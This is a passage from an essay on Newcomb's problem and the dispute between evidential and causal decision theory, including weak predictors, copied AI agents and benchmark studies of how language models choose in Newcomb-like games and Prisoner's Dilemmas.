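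EDT and CDT may also disagree in other cases, even if the agent knows itself perfectly. Sobel (1991) argued in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* that ideal followers of the two theories would choose differently in some Newcomb problems where neither act is better in every state.

### When the common cause affects the decision rule

The main objection to the tickle defence is that a common cause could affect the rule people use to turn their beliefs and desires into a choice, rather than the beliefs and desires themselves. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but the lesion makes people more likely to reason as causal decision theorists do. Causal reasoners will then smoke and tend to get cancer. Susan's craving is no evidence about whether she has the lesion, because everyone has the same craving.

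Ahmed, in a passage that Neal quotes, called it absurd to think that the lesion could cause smoking by changing people's decision rule. A realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of it. Those people have no reason to treat smoking as a sign of cancer, so they would make the same choice under EDT and CDT, and a difference in decision rules couldn't explain why they smoke. Eells objected on different grounds, arguing that the lesion may change what a rational person believes and wants, but not which rule she uses, because her rationality determines that.

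Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone knows about the correlation and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. In such a population, a difference in decision rules could explain the whole correlation. He answers Eells by pointing out that Eells's argument requires everyone to have settled on the correct decision theory. After decades of debate about Newcomb's problem, many careful people must still be wrong, whichever side is right. Neal also notes that Ahmed himself argued, in discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma, that a common cause can undermine the tickle defence by affecting how people deliberate.

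Neal's reply seems right for Newcomb's problem, whether or not it is right for lesion cases. The problem stipulates that everyone knows the setup and cares only about the money. People who choose differently must therefore differ in their decision rules or in how well they apply them, and a predictor that beats chance must be detecting something correlated with those differences. If the two groups in the earlier example were people with different styles of reasoning, even being 99% sure of your own style wouldn't make EDT recommend two-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is 0.6.

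Neal thinks Susan should smoke even if the lesion affects her decision rule. If you noticed that people you consider rational get cancer more often than people you consider irrational, you wouldn't try to protect yourself by acting irrationally. He suspects that most people's verdict about the original case also comes from intuitive causal reasoning, with the tickle defence added afterward. An evidentialist who accepts the modified case seems committed to saying that Susan should abstain, which is much harder to believe than that someone should take one box.

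### Paying to know your group

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a predictor that relies on a single gene, with one variant for one-boxers and another for two-boxers. You can take a test that shows which variant you have, either for free or for $500. Pollock held that you should take both boxes whatever the result. He concluded that you should also take both without the test, and so shouldn't pay for it.

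Ahmed replied to Pollock that different acts can be rational before and after you learn what is in the box. He added that anyone who dismisses the change in evidence because the causal facts are the same is assuming that EDT is false.

Neal argues the point further using the lesion that affects decision rules. He says that EDT would apparently have Susan pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, and then smoke regardless of the answer. He considers this clearly irrational, since she could smoke without paying. Whether EDT really recommends paying depends on what she believes beforehand, as the two-group example shows.

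Suppose the predictor's accuracy, R, is 0.6, you think each group is equally likely, and your decision to look up your group is no evidence of which one it is. Once you know your group, you will take both boxes, with a 50% chance of $1,001,000 and a 50% chance of $1,000, for an expected payoff of $501,000. If you stay ignorant and one-box, your expected payoff under EDT is $600,000. Learning your group for free therefore lowers your expected payoff by $99,000, and an EDT agent would pay up to that much to avoid learning it. If R were 0.51, the agent would pay up to $9,000.

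The answer changes if you are already sure that you would one-box without the information. That is evidence that you belong to the first group, so you should be 60% confident that you do. Looking and then taking both boxes is now worth $601,000, and EDT would pay up to $1,000 to look. Neal's claim is correct in this version. An evidentialist would buy Pollock's $500 test and expect $600,500, while a causalist with the same beliefs would take both boxes without buying it and expect $601,000.

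Looking might also count as bad news in itself, as it does in Wells's case of paying not to look in the opaque box. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) discusses a similar case, Optional Newcomb. With R at 0.6, looking is worth only $401,000, and EDT would pay up to $199,000 to stay ignorant. Neal excludes this possibility by making the test a rare piece of luck that comes after the prediction.

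| What you believe before looking | EDT value of looking | What EDT would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each group is equally likely, and looking is no evidence | $501,000 | Up to $99,000 not to know |
| You would one-box if ignorant, and looking is no evidence | $601,000 | Up to $1,000 to know |
| Looking means that the predictor probably foresaw two-boxing | $401,000 | Up to $199,000 not to know |

Isaacs and Levinstein think there is a stronger case against EDT than Optional Newcomb. In Optional Newcomb, the evidentialist's payment at least serves a purpose, since it stops her later self from making a choice that she now considers worse. In their own example, no later choice is at stake. John's captors have flipped a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds, with a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads.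 Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

John now sees a red light. Paying can't change how the coin landed. But if he is someone who pays, he may have rigged this light in the first round, which makes the light weaker evidence of tails. In a version with bright and dim lights, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. EDT therefore tells him to pay, even though the captors torture payers just as often as non-payers.

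The correlation is weak, about three percentage points, and an EDT agent acts on it because torture is so much worse than losing a dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence can't help, since the relevant correlation is with John's actual choice rather than with any prior belief or desire.

If you know enough about yourself to bring the evidential gap below 0.001, EDT recommends taking both boxes even with the weak predictor, so the case is no objection to it. Otherwise, EDT recommends giving up $1,000 because of a correlation that your choice can't influence, and its defenders have to argue that this is right.

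## What does the case tell us about AI agents that are imperfectly predicted?

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories because nobody can copy a person and watch the copy choose. Neal points out that a predictor could copy the state of an AI agent that runs on an ordinary digital computer and deliberates in an artificial environment. The predictor could then run the copy on a faster machine and see what it does before the original starts deliberating, which would make the prediction perfect. He doubts that simulation would work this well for every human, because some people's choices may depend on details too fine to measure.

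### Copying an agent and guessing about it

A copied language model may not behave exactly like the original. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same question can end differently. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers from commercial services vary even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can change a model's answers, and that a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning. A predictor who controls the hardware can presumably avoid most of this variation.

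Many predictors won't have a copy of the agent. A trading partner may know only which company's model it is dealing with, or how an earlier version behaved. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in game-theoretic scenarios. They forecast each model's behavior in new scenarios after observing it in only five to ten. The forecasts explained 51% of the variance in behavior on average and 70% at best. Explaining 51% of the variance is different from being right 51% of the time. With the standard prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing when the evidential gap is above 0.001, so even much cruder forecasts could be enough.

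### The agent might be the copy

If the predictor works by running a copy, an agent may not know whether it is the original. Neal argues that this uncertainty gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. If the agent is the original, one-boxing costs it $1,000. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the original's box. Neal treats the two possibilities as equally likely, so CDT favors one-boxing by

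½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT favors one-boxing as long as the agent thinks it has more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the copy.

The argument assumes that the copy wants the original to get the money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulated person not to care about the real one, but he accepts that CDT would recommend two-boxing to a copy that didn't care. The assumption is easier to defend for an AI agent earning money for a client, because the copy and the original would have the same goal.

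Neal has near-perfect predictors in mind, but he mentions that a careless assistant could lower the accuracy by filling the boxes wrongly. Suppose the copy always chooses as the original does and the assistant makes a mistake 49% of the time, so the accuracy R is 0.51. If the agent is the copy, one-boxing raises the chance of the million by two percentage points, which is worth $20,000. If the agent is the original, one-boxing gives up $1,000. When the agent thinks these are equally likely, CDT favors one-boxing by half of $20,000 minus half of $1,000, or $9,500. In general, one-boxing has half the advantage under CDT that it has under EDT, so an agent that can't tell whether it is the copy will switch to one-boxing at an accuracy of 50.05% under either theory.

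Neal leaves open whether the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human. He thinks the answer may depend on questions that don't arise for people, such as whether an AI and its duplicate, running in identical environments, are two conscious beings or one.

### What each theory forecasts

Under a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), the right choice depends on how the prediction is made. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever that function is computed. It takes one box if the predictor has run the same function, but it smokes in the smoking lesion case because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision.

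Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem, with the standard prizes, against a series of predictors whose accuracy rises from 50% to 99%. Assume that nothing the agent knows about itself changes those accuracies, and that the copying predictors err only by filling the boxes wrongly.

| What the predictor uses | EDT agent | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait unconnected with how the agent reasons | One box above 50.05% | Two boxes throughout | Two boxes throughout |
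| A copy, and the agent knows it is the original | One box above 50.05% | Two boxes throughout | One box above 50.05% |
| A copy, and the agent can't tell which it is | One box above 50.05% | One box above 50.05% | One box above 50.05% |

A predictor's accuracy isn't enough to forecast what an FDT agent, or even a CDT agent, will do. A predictor that relies on an earlier version of the agent's model is a hard case for FDT. Most of the decision procedure may have carried over to the current version, but FDT has no agreed measure of how similar two programs must be to count as computing the same function.

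### How well the agent knows its own habits

The EDT column also depends on what the agent knows about itself. Suppose an AI agent one-boxes on some runs and two-boxes on others, and the predictor runs one copy of it with independent random draws. If the agent knows that it one-boxes on exactly 70% of runs, it should think there is a 70% chance that the copy one-boxed, whichever choice it makes now. The evidential gap is then zero, so EDT recommends two-boxing even though the predictor used a copy.

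An agent that doesn't know its own rate learns something about it from its choice. Suppose it starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Its choice then has a two-thirds chance of matching the copy's, so the gap is one-third. If it has also seen records of n earlier runs, the gap is 1/(n + 3), whatever they show.

| Earlier runs the agent knows about | Evidential gap | EDT advantage of one box |
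|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | $332,333 |
| 10 | 0.077 | $75,923 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | $8,709 |
| 1,000 | 0.000997 | −$3 |

The agent needs about 1,000 records before EDT recommends two boxes. No person could have that many records of their own choices, but a developer could produce them for a model in an afternoon. Giving the agent these records could turn it from an EDT one-boxer into a two-boxer without changing its goals or its decision theory. The records would be less informative than the table assumes, though, because the agent in the earlier runs hadn't read them and might have chosen differently if it had.

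### A predictor that reads the policy

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a Newcomb experiment with a simple artificial agent. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that have no good grounds for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. Such an agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value across a set of hypotheses.

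The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The agent chose a policy, which was a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor read this policy and forecast one-boxing with probability p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R). A perfect predictor therefore forecast one-boxing exactly as often as the agent did it, while a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 guessed at random. The agent's average reward was

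10 × (1 − R) + 1 + p × (10 × (2R − 1) − 1).

The last bracket is positive when R is above 0.55, the usual threshold when one prize is ten times the other. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent always two-boxed when R was below 0.55 and always one-boxed when R was above it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50.

Aryal and colleagues report one-boxing rates only for the infra-Bayesian agent. They say a CDT agent would two-box, and an EDT agent would one-box when the predictor is accurate enough but would misunderstand the causal structure. So when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, the infra-Bayesian agent earns more than a CDT agent but no more than an EDT agent. The infra-Bayesian agent was also given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

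The agent's policy influences the prediction in this experiment, so it doesn't test whether one should act on a weak correlation. A causal decision theorist who could choose a policy before the predictor read it would choose to one-box. Once the boxes' contents are fixed, the same theorist takes both. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) similarly argues that a CDT agent would rewrite its own code in advance to avoid two-boxing, but would still two-box if it faced the boxes unmodified. With the standard prizes and a 51% predictor, the rewrite would be worth $19,000 if the predictor examined the new code. If the predictor used only the model's brand, the rewrite would cost the agent $1,000.

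Repeated play can also give a CDT agent a reason to one-box. Suppose the predictor looks at the agent's previous choice and forecasts the same choice 51% of the time. One-boxing now costs the agent $1,000 but raises the chance of $1 million in the next round by two percentage points. The agent's choice causes that increase, so under CDT the agent should one-box in every round except the last.

An agent that learns by trial and error may still end up two-boxing. In 2021, James Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act and come to favor the act with the higher estimate. As Aryal and colleagues report, Bell's group showed that when rewards depend on the policy, these learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning ones they would still prefer after settling on them. They may therefore never reach the best policy.

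Suppose that in the game with $1 and $10, the predictor reads policies perfectly and the learner currently one-boxes 90% of the time. The opaque box is full 90% of the time whichever act the learner performs, so one-boxing pays $9 on average and two-boxing pays $10. As the learner shifts toward two-boxing, the box is full less often, but two-boxing still pays $1 more. The learner ends up always two-boxing and earning $1 a round, when it could have earned $10 by always one-boxing. If the predictor instead foresaw each individual act, the learner's average payoffs would be the expected values that EDT uses, and it would learn to one-box.

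### Tests of language models

In a December 2024 study of language models on Newcomb-like problems, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to one-box. According to Epoch AI, the DTBench benchmark now has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about what a model itself favors. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions with objective answers correctly. So the best models understand these problems very well, but that result doesn't show which theory they would follow.

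No published test appears to vary the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem while keeping everything else fixed, so it is unknown whether models that one-box when the predictor is 99% accurate would also do so when it is 51% accurate.

An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, varied the prize instead. Seven models all said they would take one box in the standard problem. When the prize dropped from $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. With that prize, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek assumed an accuracy of 99% and correctly calculated that two-boxing had the higher expected value. Grok 4 got the same result, about $1,010 for two boxes and $990 for one, but still chose one box, so it wasn't following EDT or CDT. The test used single conversations,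 so repeating it might give different answers.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the accuracy. In it, nine language models played a Prisoner's Dilemma and were told that the other player's decision-making was anywhere from 0% to 100% similar to their own. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. With these payoffs, EDT favors cooperating when the evidential gap is above 0.5.

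Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%, which fits neither CDT nor EDT.

A similarity score of 60% can mean different things. If it means a 60% chance that the players choose alike, the other player is only 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect, and an EDT agent should defect. If it means that the other player follows your reasoning with 60% probability and otherwise defects, the difference is 60 points and an EDT agent should cooperate. In the reasoning that Kundu and colleagues examined, models that treated the score as a probability usually took it the second way.

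The models also responded to the stakes. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation, which lowered the required gap to 0.2 in one version and 0.1 in another. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B then nearly always cooperated once similarity reached a threshold, which ranged from 10% to 30%. This is roughly what EDT recommends, but even a gap of 0.1 is a hundred times the gap that the standard Newcomb prizes require.

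Some models cooperated without good evidence of a correlation. When Kundu and colleagues told the models the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded it. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. An EDT agent wouldn't, because a random score is no evidence of what the other player will do. A model that one-boxes when told the predictor is 51% accurate might likewise be reacting to the word "predictor" rather than the number.

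### How a weak predictor can take money from a CDT agent

Causal decision theorists object that an EDT agent gives up a sure $1,000 because of a barely accurate predictor. But such a predictor can also make a CDT agent lose money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a paper that Neal discusses, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer imagine a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't choose.

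At least one box must be full, so the buyer's probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a 50% or higher probability of being full, which makes its expected value at least $1.50. CDT recommends paying $1 for it. But the box that the buyer chooses is empty whenever the seller predicted that choice. A purchase returns (1 − R) × $3 on average, which is less than the $1 price if R is above two-thirds.

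A weaker predictor can do the same with a smaller prize. The following numbers extend Oesterheld and Conitzer's example and are not their own. Suppose the seller is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02 in each filled box. By CDT's calculation, at least one box is worth $1.01 or more, so a buyer who pays $1 expects to gain at least a cent. But the chosen box is full only 49% of the time, so the buyer gets back about 99 cents on average and loses about one cent. An EDT agent would decline, because choosing a box is evidence that it is empty.

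At an accuracy of 51%, the trick works with any prize between $2 and about $2.04, and the seller makes less than two cents per sale on average. The buyer would win almost half the time and might not notice the loss for a long time. After roughly 10,000 purchases, the expected loss would be about $100, as large as the typical effect of luck, and an AI agent that trades automatically could make that many purchases.

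The buyer could avoid losing money on average by choosing between the boxes with a coin toss that the seller can't predict. The chosen box would then be full at least half the time, and the buyer would gain at least a cent per purchase on average. But CDT gives the buyer no reason to toss the coin, because under CDT a random choice is worth no more than taking whichever box seems more likely to be full.
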